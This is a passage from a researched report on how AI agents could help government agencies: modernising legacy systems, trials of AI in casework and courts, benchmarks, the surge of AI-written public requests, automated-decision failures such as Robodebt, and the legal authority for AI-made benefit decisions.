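Canada's government launched the Phoenix pay system in 2016 to pay about 290,000 federal employees. The software had to apply more than 80,000 pay rules. In 2012 IBM, which built it, estimated that it would cost C$274 million, but the department in charge had approval for C$155 million. Managers kept to the budget by removing functions, including some for back pay, and by cutting tests. They also canceled a pilot in a single department. The government also eliminated the jobs of about 1,200 pay advisers and moved their work to a new center with fewer, less experienced staff. By mid-2017 errors in employees' pay added up to more than C$500 million. The Auditor General called the project an "incomprehensible failure" of management and oversight.

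The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had an electronic health record system built by its own staff, with about 130 local versions. In 2018 the VA signed a ten-year contract with Cerner, worth up to $10 billion and awarded without competitive bidding, to replace that system with a commercial product. The first hospital switched over in October 2020. In 2022 the department's inspector general found that the new system had sent more than 11,000 orders for care, such as referrals to specialists, to a queue that staff did not know about, because the orders named destinations that the system did not recognize. The VA identified 149 patients who were harmed. It paused new installations in 2023, when the system was running at five sites.

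The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps the official record of each individual's tax account in its Individual Master File, which dates from the 1960s. Much of its software is written in assembly language, which is close to raw machine instructions and which few programmers now learn. The IRS spent billions on a replacement in the 1990s and abandoned most of it. A second replacement was processing tens of millions of simpler returns by 2009, when the agency stopped extending it and began a third. Congress kept changing the tax code throughout, so programmers had to keep the old system up to date while they built the new one.

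| Case | Cause | Kind | Could coding agents have fixed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Over 80,000 pay rules to reproduce | Unclear requirements | Partly, by listing the rules and finding conflicts |
| Phoenix | Functions and tests cut to fit the budget | Management | Partly, by making them cheap enough to keep |
| Phoenix | Pay advisers gone before the software worked | Management | No |
| Veterans' records | Orders with unrecognized destinations | Data | Partly, by checking old orders against the new system |
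| Veterans' records | Hospitals with different ways of working | Unclear requirements | No |
| Veterans' records | One supplier, chosen without competition | Contracting | No |
| Tax file | Core software in assembly language | Coding | Largely |
| Tax file | Tax law that changed during the work | Unclear requirements | Partly, by making updates faster |
| Tax file | Changes of strategy between attempts | Management | No |

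Only one of these nine causes is mainly about coding. Famous disasters are not a representative sample, because a project that fails quietly through bad programming seldom gets a public inquiry. But GAO, which looked at many more projects, reached a similar diagnosis of weak planning, requirements and oversight.

### Two rewrites in 2026

Bun is a popular tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He wanted to move Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes in unusual detail how he did this with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

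Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the old code should look in the new language, and Claude wrote this up as a guide. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Two separate copies reviewed each piece of new code. They could see the change but not the reasoning behind it, and Sumner had told them to look for faults. The first full run went wrong within minutes because copies sharing one workspace undid one another's work. When something like that happened, Sumner changed the copies' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

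None of the translated code worked at first. Agents then repaired it until it passed all of Bun's existing tests. On one version of Linux, there were more than 60,000 tests, which made almost 1.4 million checks. Bun's developers had written the tests in a third language, so they worked on both the old and new versions. The job took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

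Users had to wait longer for the new code, which became Bun's main version on May 14 but did not reach a stable release until August 20 (Bun, 2026). In between, Anthropic's security tool reviewed the code 11 times, and the developers fixed 19 bugs that the translation had introduced. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, noted in late July that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a release and that one of its automated accounts had 2,475 proposed changes waiting. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists a series of promised release dates that slipped.

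The release also contained many new features, so the translation does not explain all of the delay. The period from first translation to stable release was 109 days. Compared with Sumner's estimate of a year, the coding was about 33 times faster, but reaching a release was only about three times faster. That second ratio may be too high or too low, because a rewrite by people would also have needed testing before release.

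GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, did its rewrite more gradually. It moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) states in its summary that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". Stephen Toub, who led the work, said it took about $120,000 in model use and three weeks of his own time, and thought a whole team would once have needed a year or two, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). The team replaced one component at a time and published 135 releases along the way, so users never had to switch to a new program all at once. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) counts 128 separate changes.

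GitHub advertised this as the work of "just one engineer" and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers that true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other software. No person read all 800,000 lines. Both companies make money from AI coding tools, so they had reason to publicize a success, but the products are in public use and serious faults would be hard to hide.

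### Why these were good projects for AI

Both teams already had a program that did what they wanted. Engineer's Codex argues that this makes a rewrite well suited to agents because the old program serves as the specification, but adds that agents miss the program's hidden behavior.

More than a million test checks missed two of Bun's bugs. In the first, the old Zig code ignored a stray byte at the end of certain text files, but the new Rust code crashed on it. In the second, the programmer had put a necessary step inside an internal check. Zig always ran the check, but Rust leaves such checks out of finished products, so the step worked on the developers' machines and disappeared for users. In a benefits system, the equivalent of the stray byte could be a blank field in a 1970s earnings record. The old program skips it, but the new one might refuse to pay the claimant.

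*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, by the Dutch software engineering professor Van Deursen, responds to a Microsoft job advertisement whose stated ideal was that one engineer could convert a million lines of code in a month. Van Deursen admired the ambition but called it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernize several million lines within months, and he worried that government and bank executives would want to believe it. Bun and Copilot have weakened his case on well-tested programs of up to a million lines, but they are not evidence about the old government systems he had in mind, which may be many times larger and have few tests.

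### Government conversions so far

Governments have published far fewer results. In March 2025 Wired reported that DOGE wanted to move the Social Security Administration off COBOL, a business programming language from 1959, within months. The agency had more than 60 million lines of COBOL, and its own 2017 plan had allowed about five years for the move. No government appears to have publicly documented a completed AI conversion on that scale.

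The cost of AI probably does not explain that. Bun's translation cost about 31 cents per line of old code, and GitHub's about 15 cents per line of new code. At those rates, 60 million lines would cost between $9 million and $18 million, a tiny sum for an agency that pays out more than a trillion dollars a year. The agency would still have to work out what the code is supposed to do, test it, and move the records while it kept paying everyone, and that work has always been more expensive than translation.

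Fast progress in AI can delay a project. The IRS reportedly paused much of its modernization in March 2025 to reconsider it in light of new AI tools. Waiting a year for better tools can be sensible once, but the same argument will apply the next year, and an agency that accepts it every year will never start.

An agency may also see little of the saving. Lewis notes that contractors do most federal IT work and that budget rules often keep agencies from retaining what they save, which gives agencies a reason to spend their full budgets. When cloud computing became cheaper, she writes, the government rarely saved money as a result. She also warns that vendors sell moves from one outdated system to a slightly newer one as "AI-ready". The Technology Modernization Fund gives some idea of how slowly savings arrive. GAO found that by June 2025 the fund had invested about $1.03 billion in 68 projects.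 Of these, 24 were expected to save $1.06 billion, but savings so far came to $13.5 million. Many projects had not finished, so the total should rise.

### How far to move the base rate

An agency can use Bayes' rule to update the odds that its project will succeed. It multiplies the starting odds by how likely the evidence would be if the project were going to succeed, then divides by how likely the evidence would be if the project were going to fail. If the agency starts from a 30% chance of finishing on time and on budget, its starting odds are 3 to 7.

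Bun and Copilot are direct evidence about projects like a letter-printing program with clear rules and thorough tests, so the agency might use a ratio of 8 for that program. The odds become 24 to 7, a 77% chance of success. For the main payment system, with undocumented rules and no good tests, the ratio is much closer to 1, because Bun would probably have succeeded whether or not AI can recover forgotten benefit rules. A ratio of 1.5 gives odds of 4.5 to 7, or 39%. The ratios are guesses, and they should be lower if companies publicize their successful rewrites and keep quiet about the others. Still, the evidence reasonably supports a large improvement for the letter-printing program and a small one for the payment system.

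The payment system is one of the harder cases for several reasons. Nobody may remember why the program treats some widows differently, and the reason could be a 1987 court settlement that still binds the agency. The statute may change halfway through the project. Bun's users could keep the old version until the new one worked, but claimants cannot choose which program calculates their checks. Wrong automated decisions have already caused serious harm in several countries.

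AI can make the payment system easier to rewrite, however. Agents could read the old code and write out its rules in plain English for examiners and lawyers to check. Running the old and new programs on ten years of past claims and comparing the payments would supply the missing tests. The developers of the Ladybird web browser used a similar comparison in early 2026, when AI agents helped them translate about 25,000 lines of code in about two weeks. They required the old and new code to produce identical output, down to the byte.

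Suppose the agency pays two million people a month and the two programs disagree on one payment in a thousand, or 2,000 a month. An agent could sort these differences by cause, which might leave staff with only 15 questions to answer. Some causes would be mistakes in the new program. Others would be rules that nobody had written down, or old errors that had underpaid people for years. Matching the old program would be wrong where it had underpaid people, and the agency would have to ask its lawyers what it owed.

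Cheap code also makes failure less expensive. If a translation costs $200,000 and takes three months, the agency can throw away a bad one and try again, which it could not do with a five-year contract. It can also move one type of benefit at a time, as GitHub did with its components. This should reduce the extreme overruns that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found, since a problem in one small part is less likely to spread. The old and new systems would still have to exchange records during the transition, and moving the records and training the staff would cost about as much as before.

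All this depends on what managers do with the time they save. If programming takes three months instead of two years, the agency has time to run both systems side by side for a year before it relies on the new one. Managers under the kind of pressure that led the Phoenix managers to cut their tests might instead launch a year early.

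## AI agents in analysis, planning and casework

Once the disability agency has its contract, its security approval and records that software can read, its AI agents can start on the office work, which is mostly analysis, planning and casework. Analysts explain what is happening, for example why one region approves more claims than another. Planners decide what staff should do next, such as which examiners take which claims. Caseworkers decide individual cases.

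| Work | What goes in | What an agent does | What comes out | How errors show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Reports, statistics, past decisions | Searches, summarizes, calculates | A briefing or forecast | A reader checks the sources, or nobody notices |
| Planning | Goals, budgets, staff workloads | Compares options, assigns work, sets dates | A schedule, budget or priority list | Missed targets, months later, with many possible causes |
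| Casework | One person's file and the rules | Gathers evidence, asks for what is missing, applies the rules | A proposed decision with reasons | An audit, or an appeal if the person files one |

Mistakes in casework are the easiest to count, because an auditor can reopen a sample of files and decide them again. A wrong figure in a briefing may do more damage, since a manager could rely on it to change a rule for every claimant. Bad plans are the hardest to recognize, because nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out.

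### Randomized trials

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 residents, compared with 22 in the European Union, and had 2.26 million cases pending at the end of 2024, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant for the country's trial courts, and describe it in *Courts of Tomorrow*. They randomly assigned 1,559 judges in 118 courts to three groups. The first got the assistant and training in how to use it, the second got the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third got only the general training. Judges with the targeted training were more likely to adopt the tool. The number of resolved cases rose by 6.3%, with no obvious decline in the quality of judgments, according to AInauten (2026), a news digest. That is a real gain for an overloaded court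 system, and JudgeGPT ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

A smaller trial in Colorado measured the work more closely and found almost no benefit. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, a state adjudicator sends them follow-up questions before deciding on unemployment benefits. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool that suggested topics and drafted the questions. Eight adjudicators worked through 200 past claims, using the tool in some weeks and not in others. The state's quality reviewers then compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

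The tool saved an average of four seconds per claim, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the reviewers saw no overall difference in quality. Yet all eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and half of them believed it saved time. The tool's unedited drafts also beat the questionnaires that the state had originally sent, by 54% to 31% with the rest tied. An agency that had looked only at those results would probably have bought the tool. But the questionnaires that the adjudicators wrote without AI also beat the originals, by 56% to 26%, perhaps because these adjudicators were unusually skilled, had no backlog, or took more care during an experiment.

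Colorado's claims data could not leave the state's own computing environment, so the researchers used a small open model that they could run there. A stronger model might have done better. Many agencies have similar privacy rules, which can limit them to weaker models than the leading ones.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, avoided the problem of outdated models by setting the AI's accuracy in advance. They gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 hard multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the US food-benefit program. Caseworkers without help got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

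Caseworkers scored 76% with a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time. This was a 27-point gain, but they would have done much better by copying its answers. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy from 75% to about 30%. Their opinion of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy. They took a median of about 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without. About 37% of participants failed an attention check, but caseworkers in a busy office may be similarly inattentive.

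Better AI may not remove the absorption lag by itself, because even a perfect model leaves a large gap if the people who make the final choice can't judge its advice. Use of such a tool can also fade, as it tended to in a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for Los Angeles caseworkers, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. Government staff who decide SNAP claims know the rules better than nonprofit caseworkers do, so they may gain less. Anthropic and the nonprofit Code for America announced in May that they were developing a tool for these officials, according to GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026).

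Two experiments with planning had worse results. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) studied Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where managers assigned cases to some analysts and an algorithm assigned them to others. The algorithm's assignments reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points, while suggesting a completion date for a case raised that share by about 4 points. Perhaps the managers did better because they knew things about their analysts that weren't in any database.

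In Senegal, inspectors selected half of one year's tax audits and a risk-scoring formula selected the other half. The World Bank version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, reports that the formula's audits found 47% less evasion and that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry them out. An AI agent could read far more than a scoring formula, including old audit reports and company filings, but it would still depend on inspectors to carry out audits they had not chosen.

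Budget planning may also have no correct answer to check a model's draft against. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), models from four companies divided up social budgets for Spain and Germany. The prompt and spending categories were identical, so any difference came mainly from the choice of model. The study also cites Fisher and colleagues, who found that people who consult a biased model shift their own spending choices toward its bias, largely without noticing. An agency that asks one model for a draft budget may also be choosing a political position.

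AI has produced better results in analysis, though in smaller tests. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which staff who used AI to answer questions about documents scored 17% higher for quality, but AI brought no such gain in data analysis. In a British government test, a review of research on technology and economic growth took 23% less time with AI, according to PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports but who won* (2025).

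### What benchmarks leave out

Trials are slow, so officials often turn to benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI helps people with SNAP, is among the benchmarks closest to the work of a benefits office. In October the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 76.93%. Each test cost $3.95 and took about half an hour.

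The format of a question can affect a chatbot's accuracy as much as the subject does. Gosciak and colleagues tested a real caseworker chatbot on 89 questions in two forms. It got 85% right when it could choose from a list of answers and 76% when it had to write its own, as it usually would with claimants' questions.

*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, by Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, sets out criteria for a benchmark that would help a government decide whether to use an agent. The tasks should be realistic, should come from public-sector work or be subject to the same requirements, and should depend on one another like the steps of a real process. The results should include cost and fairness as well as accuracy.

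When each step of a process depends on the earlier ones, accuracy on separate steps can overstate how often an agent gets the whole process right. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and any error spoils the claim, it completes only about 60% of claims correctly. Its score on a benchmark that graded the steps separately would be 95%. An average can also hide unequal treatment. If one claimant in ten has mostly handwritten records, and the agent decides 70% of those claims correctly and 97.8% of the others, its overall accuracy is still 95%.

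Rystrøm and colleagues searched more than 1,300 papers and found 518 that presented benchmarks for agents. Of these, 308 used realistic tasks. Of those 308, 94 also tested a connected process, and eight of the 94 were about public work. None of the eight reported both cost and fairness. Only 1.9% of the 518 measured fairness.

A language model did most of the sorting, and it agreed poorly with human readers about which benchmarks tested a connected process. It passed more benchmarks than they did, so the true number is probably below 94, and the finding that no benchmark met every criterion is likely to hold. An agency can still use a commercial benchmark to rule out a bad model, but it needs to test models on its own closed claims to choose a good one.

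### What agencies estimate for themselves

Agencies' own estimates are the most common evidence but also the weakest. A State Department official estimated in October that the department's chatbot, StateChat, saves people about two hours a week on average, as Will reported. That is 5% of a 40-hour week. The UK government had earlier announced savings of nearly two working weeks per person per year, or about 4%, after a three-month trial with more than 20,000 civil servants.

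People are poor judges of the time they save, as the Colorado adjudicators showed. A British report on AI coding assistants found savings of 56 minutes a day but acknowledged that optimism might have inflated the answers, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*. Even real savings may not raise productivity. Britain's business department ran a three-month trial of Microsoft's Copilot with 1,000 licenses and found no conclusive evidence that the time saved made people measurably more productive, Resultsense (2025) reports.

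If 1,000 examiners each save two hours a week, the agency gains the equivalent of 50 full-time examiners. But those hours come a few minutes at a time, so claimants benefit only if managers assign each examiner more claims or move some examiners to the backlog.

### Ranking 70 government functions

To help governments decide where to begin, the World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026), written with the consulting firm Capgemini, ranks 70 functions, such as fraud detection and budget planning, by their readiness for AI agents. Experts scored each function from one to four on nine questions. Three cover potential: whether software can do the work, whether the work needs an agent or only simpler software, and whether there is enough of it to matter. Three cover the practical obstacles of poor data, old computer systems and staff resistance. The last three cover bias,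 the harm an error could do, and privacy.

The report averages each set of three and calculates:

readiness = potential − (obstacles + risk) / 2

The World Economic Forum rates 70 government functions on their readiness for AI agents, and classes ten as highly ready, 25 as moderately ready and 35 as not very ready. Monitoring computer networks for attacks ranks first and managing employees' performance ranks last. Calculating and paying benefits ranks 12th, with a readiness score of 1.50, which is its score for potential (3.33) minus the average of its scores for obstacles (1.33) and risk (2.33). Deciding who is eligible for a benefit ranks 61st, below drafting policy options (49th) and planning budgets (53rd).

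These scores are expert opinions, and Capgemini sells this kind of project. The formula gives little weight to the harm errors could cause. Raising that score from lowest to highest reduces a function's readiness by only half a point, and a two-point rise in the volume score would more than offset it. An agency would be safer treating severe harm as a reason to stop than as one item in an average. The report is also inconsistent about eligibility decisions, which it describes as an example of medium readiness but ranks near the bottom of its list.

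Still, the ranking is useful for separating tasks within a single claim. The disability agency could let agents calculate payments long before it let them decide who is disabled. But even calculation can go badly wrong, as it did in Australia.

### Estonia's assistants, and two systems that accused people wrongly

Estonia has taken a cautious route with Bürokratt. The Inter-American Development Bank's *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026) reports that the network connects AI assistants at more than 18 public bodies. A person states what she needs, and the system helps identify the right services and steps, so she does not have to work out which agency to ask. Estonia had a head start because its public databases have exchanged records through a common system since 2001 and nearly all residents have a digital identity.

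Ukraine's Diia.AI goes further by completing a service for the user, issuing an official income certificate after a short conversation. By April 2026 more than 290,000 people had used the assistant and it had issued over 7,000 certificates, according to the World Economic Forum. A wrong answer from either system could still lead someone not to claim a benefit she is entitled to. But the user starts the exchange, and neither assistant is meant to take money from her.

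From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The software compared the income that recipients had reported every two weeks with the annual income in their tax records. When the two did not match, it often divided the annual figure evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the result.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would record her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, when she had truthfully reported nothing. She then had to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from an employer that had closed.

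Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year, and the new system could send that many letters in a week. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, which based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, condemned the scheme in 2023 as "neither fair nor legal".

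Michigan made some of the same mistakes. In 2013, its unemployment agency introduced an automated fraud system that also spread people's earnings evenly over weeks they had not worked. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many former claimants no longer checked, and treated silence as evidence of fraud. The state demanded repayment and added a penalty of four times the amount. Magesh and colleagues write that the system falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000. When the state reviewed about 22,000 of the automated findings, it reversed 93% of them. Staff involvement was not enough of a safeguard either, because a later review found that about 44% of the accusations staff had some part in were also wrong.

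Neither system needed modern AI. The failures came from a false assumption about income, notices that didn't reach people, and a rule that put the burden of proof on the accused, not from arithmetic errors. Rystrøm and colleagues note that research often attributes failures like Michigan's to too much attention to the decision and too little to the steps before and after it. Both schemes combined calculating benefits with detecting fraud, which the World Economic Forum ranks 12th and 13th of its 70 functions.

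AI agents could request and read thousands of payslips that no government had the staff to check, which would remove the excuse for averaging people's incomes. But an agent instructed to average would send the same wrongful debt letters, with more persuasive explanations. One protection is to let software approve claims or stop a debt by itself, but require evidence about the particular person before anyone demands money. Another is to start with a few hundred cases and count how many people successfully object.

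### When the public has agents too

People can also use AI to deal with the government, which can lead to agentic flooding. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses the term for increases in the complexity as well as the number of requests, if AI agents cause the increase and it substantially strains a service. The paper counts ordinary chatbots as agents, since most can now search the web.

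The effort of understanding the rules, filling in forms and persisting after a rejection stops many people from applying for government help, including many who are entitled to it. AI reduces that effort, so more people apply, and each can submit more applications. Earlier technology had a similar effect in Boston, where reports of problems such as potholes rose by 33% after the city introduced an app for reporting them.

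Schmitz and colleagues looked for flooding of government services in 12 countries. They considered 2,288 services and kept only the cases in which officials or a reputable outside source attributed a change in demand to AI. This left 84 cases in 11 countries, and in 87% of them the cause was easily produced, legally sophisticated text. People still submitted the text by hand, and there was no evidence yet of agents using government websites by themselves. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%.

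Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people tried to obtain disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. The strain has been moderate so far, and these cases do not establish how much of the increase AI caused. Some of the surges began before ChatGPT appeared, and officials are more likely to notice AI in a strange letter than in a neatly completed form.

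A service is most vulnerable to a surge of AI-written requests when a successful request is worth money or obliges the government to act, and when the difficulty of making one was the main thing keeping numbers down. Open text boxes and a lack of limits on the length or number of requests increase the risk. Tax appeals, small court claims, and disability programs with complicated forms and monthly payments all fit this description. Purchasing offices face a similar problem with AI-written bids.

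Governments can respond by discouraging requests or by handling more of them. Fees, in-person appointments and limits on submissions work quickly, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. But these measures discourage poor and vulnerable people most, and many countries forbid charging for welfare applications. Cutting benefits or narrowing eligibility can also reduce demand but normally requires legislation.

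Building capacity avoids most of these harms but takes longer. An agency can replace free text with structured forms, check identities electronically, or pay some benefits without an application when it already has the facts it needs. It can also use AI to sort and process requests. In 25% of the 84 cases, governments had responded with AI tools, usually for a single step. Schmitz and colleagues expect fees and similar barriers to be the default in a crisis because nothing else will be ready in time. They want governments to identify their most exposed services now, add digital identity checks, and settle which responses are legal.

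### Faster offices and the same wait

Suppose the disability agency receives 10,000 claims a month, decides 10,000, and has 60,000 waiting, so a new claimant waits six months. AI then lets examiners read 30% faster. If nothing else changed, they could decide 13,000 claims a month and clear the backlog in 20 months.

But suppose claimants' agents make the average file 30% longer, with more records and legal argument. If reading takes up all the examiners' time, they are back to 10,000 decisions a month, and the wait is still six months. If the number of claims also rises by 10%, the backlog grows by 1,000 a month. After a year 72,000 people are waiting, and a new claimant waits more than seven months, even though the agency has better software and works faster.

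If the files stay the same length and claims rise to 13,000 a month, the backlog remains at 60,000 but the wait falls to about four and a half months. The agency helps 3,000 more people a month, a large improvement if most of them are entitled to benefits. This also costs more, and agencies often assume in their budgets that many eligible people will not apply.

Faster decisions can also move the delay to the next office, a risk that *AI and Judicial Productivity* raises about an AI tool in the courts of Fortaleza, Brazil. If a benefits agency denies claims faster, more people will appeal, and AI will help them write the appeals. Many of those appeals deserve to succeed, since 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect, according to a figure that Magesh and colleagues cite. The hearing office would need more judges, or faster ones like those in Pakistan, to keep up.

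Faster reading also can't shorten the wait for information. In Colorado, an adjudicator drafts questions in minutes, but collecting the answers can take weeks because workers and employers are slow to reply. Agents on both sides could help, since a claimant's agent could find a missing document and return it the same day. This would shorten the wait only if the claimant already had the document, and not if a hospital had to find it in a paper archive.

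## Who has legal authority to decide

An AI agent could assess a disability claim correctly and still have no power to deny it. A denial takes legal effect because a statute gives an official the power to decide claims, the official makes the decision or lawfully delegates it, and the claimant gets reasons and a way to challenge the denial. If any of these is missing, a court can overturn the denial, even if the claimant never qualified for benefits.

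In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US agency that funds scholarship, canceled more than 1,400 grants. DOGE staff had used ChatGPT to look for grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that the agency's chairperson signed the notices, but DOGE drafted and sent them without the power to do so. In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations were "unlawful, unconstitutional, ultra vires [beyond legal power], and without legal effect", according to *federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding* by ACLS, a group that had sued. She also found violations of free speech and equal protection, CBS News reported. DOGE would have lacked authority even if its staff had compiled the list by hand, and using AI was no defense, because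 McMahon saw no distinction between the government and ChatGPT, its chosen tool.

### Passing the power to software

Statutes usually give a power to the head of an agency, who cannot decide every case personally. The Social Security Act, for example, tells the Commissioner of Social Security to decide claims and allows the Commissioner to delegate that power to the agency's "officers and employees". Software is not an officer or an employee. If an examiner considers an AI agent's recommendation and adopts it, the examiner has made the decision, using the agent as a tool. If the agent issues a denial that no examiner has considered, it is unclear whether anyone with legal power has decided the claim.

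In 2018, an Australian court considered whether a computer-generated letter was a government decision. A tax official had entered details into a computer, which produced a letter telling a taxpayer named Pintarich that a single payment would settle his debt. The tax office later said it had never agreed to waive the interest. Most of the judges sided with the tax office because a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion, and no official had concluded that the interest should be waived. The reasoning helped the government in this case, but a claimant could use it to challenge a denial that no official had considered.

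A legislature can settle in one sentence whether a computer may make an official decision. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets either an official or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" decide a benefit claim. The responsible official does not have to consider each case.

Without such a law, US agencies are safer using agents to advise than to decide. In a 2004 telecommunications case, a federal appeals court held that agency heads may normally delegate decisions to their subordinates but not to outsiders, unless Congress permits it, though outsiders may still gather facts and give advice. A similar distinction applies to "inherently governmental functions", such as binding the government to a contract, which federal law reserves for government employees because they are so closely tied to the public interest. The law was written to keep agencies from giving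 this work to contractors, and it does not specify whether software that an agency runs itself counts as a contractor. Special Operations Command avoided the question by promising, in the solicitation that Burr & Forman discuss, not to delegate decisions to any AI tool.

The rules on contracts are especially strict. A contracting officer must be an individual with a written appointment that states any limits on their authority. Since a 1947 Supreme Court case about crop insurance, people who deal with the government have borne the risk that an official lacks the authority to make a promise. If the disability agency's purchasing agent accepted a supplier's offer by email, the supplier might have no contract unless an authorized official approved the deal afterwards. Albania's Diella has no such power either, since the prime minister holds it.

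The US Constitution also requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint anyone who holds a continuing office with significant authority. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court applied this rule to judges who ran hearings inside the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI agent cannot hold an office or swear the oath that officers must take, so it could not replace such a judge. Most claims examiners are ordinary employees, so the rule affects appeals much more than first decisions.

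Delegation also requires knowing who is acting. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a department whose accountable official cannot tell which AI agents are acting, under whose authority or on what data. If a contractor's agent and two agencies' agents handle one claim together, it may be impossible to trace a mistake to any of them. The paper proposes a registry that gives each agent an identifiable owner. Claimants would then know whom to sue, although registration would not give an agent any legal power.

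### Reasons and a chance to object

Under a rule from a 1943 Supreme Court case, American courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, so the agency cannot defend it later with new ones. The Social Security Act also requires disability denials to include a discussion of the evidence and the reasons for the decision, in understandable language.

A language model can write a clearer denial letter than most agencies do, but its explanation may not describe what led to the denial. Nicholas Caputo, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, points out in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) that people have the same problem, since an examiner may not know why she found one claimant more convincing than another. He suggests testing an AI's stated reasons against its behavior in similar cases. Suppose an AI agent denies a claim and gives as its reason that the applicant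 can do a desk job. The agency could change the medical record to show that she cannot sit for more than ten minutes, then run the claim again. If the agent still denies it, the stated reason was probably not the real one. This test would not work on a human examiner, who would remember the first file.

This test works only if the agency keeps the agent's inputs and outputs. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) explains how agencies should decide which of these materials, including audit trails, are federal records. Keeping the materials matters most when the agent's notes contain a reason that the final letter leaves out.

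The Constitution also protects people from losing benefits without due process. The leading case, *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), was about disability payments. The Supreme Court weighed how much the person would lose, how likely the procedure was to produce a mistake, how much a better procedure would help, and the burden it would place on the government. The Court let the government stop George Eldridge's payments before a hearing, partly because he could have a full one afterwards. The test does not require a person to make the first decision. An AI agent that made fewer mistakes than human examiners would strengthen the government's case, although the Supreme Court has not ruled on AI agents that decide benefits.

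### White House rules on high-impact AI

The current federal rules on AI come from an April 2025 memo in which OMB defined high-impact AI and set minimum safeguards for it. Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, have someone who did not help develop it review an assessment of its effects, train its operators and monitor it. People affected must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system.

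The memo presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for deciding benefit claims, detecting benefit fraud or setting penalties. Human oversight does not by itself take a system out of this category, so the disability agency could not avoid the safeguards just by having a clerk sign each decision. An official would have to explain in writing why the agent's output was not a principal basis for the decisions, and the agency would have to publish a summary.

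Agencies have other ways around the safeguards. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, but must publish a summary and recertify the waiver every year. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer approves them. Agencies can also read the definition of high-impact AI narrowly. The memo lists screening of job applicants among the presumed high-impact uses, but in August 2026 the federal personnel agency said AI that only supports evaluating applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). A similar memo for the disability agency could free a claims agent from the safeguards without involving Congress or a court.

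### Automated decisions in Europe

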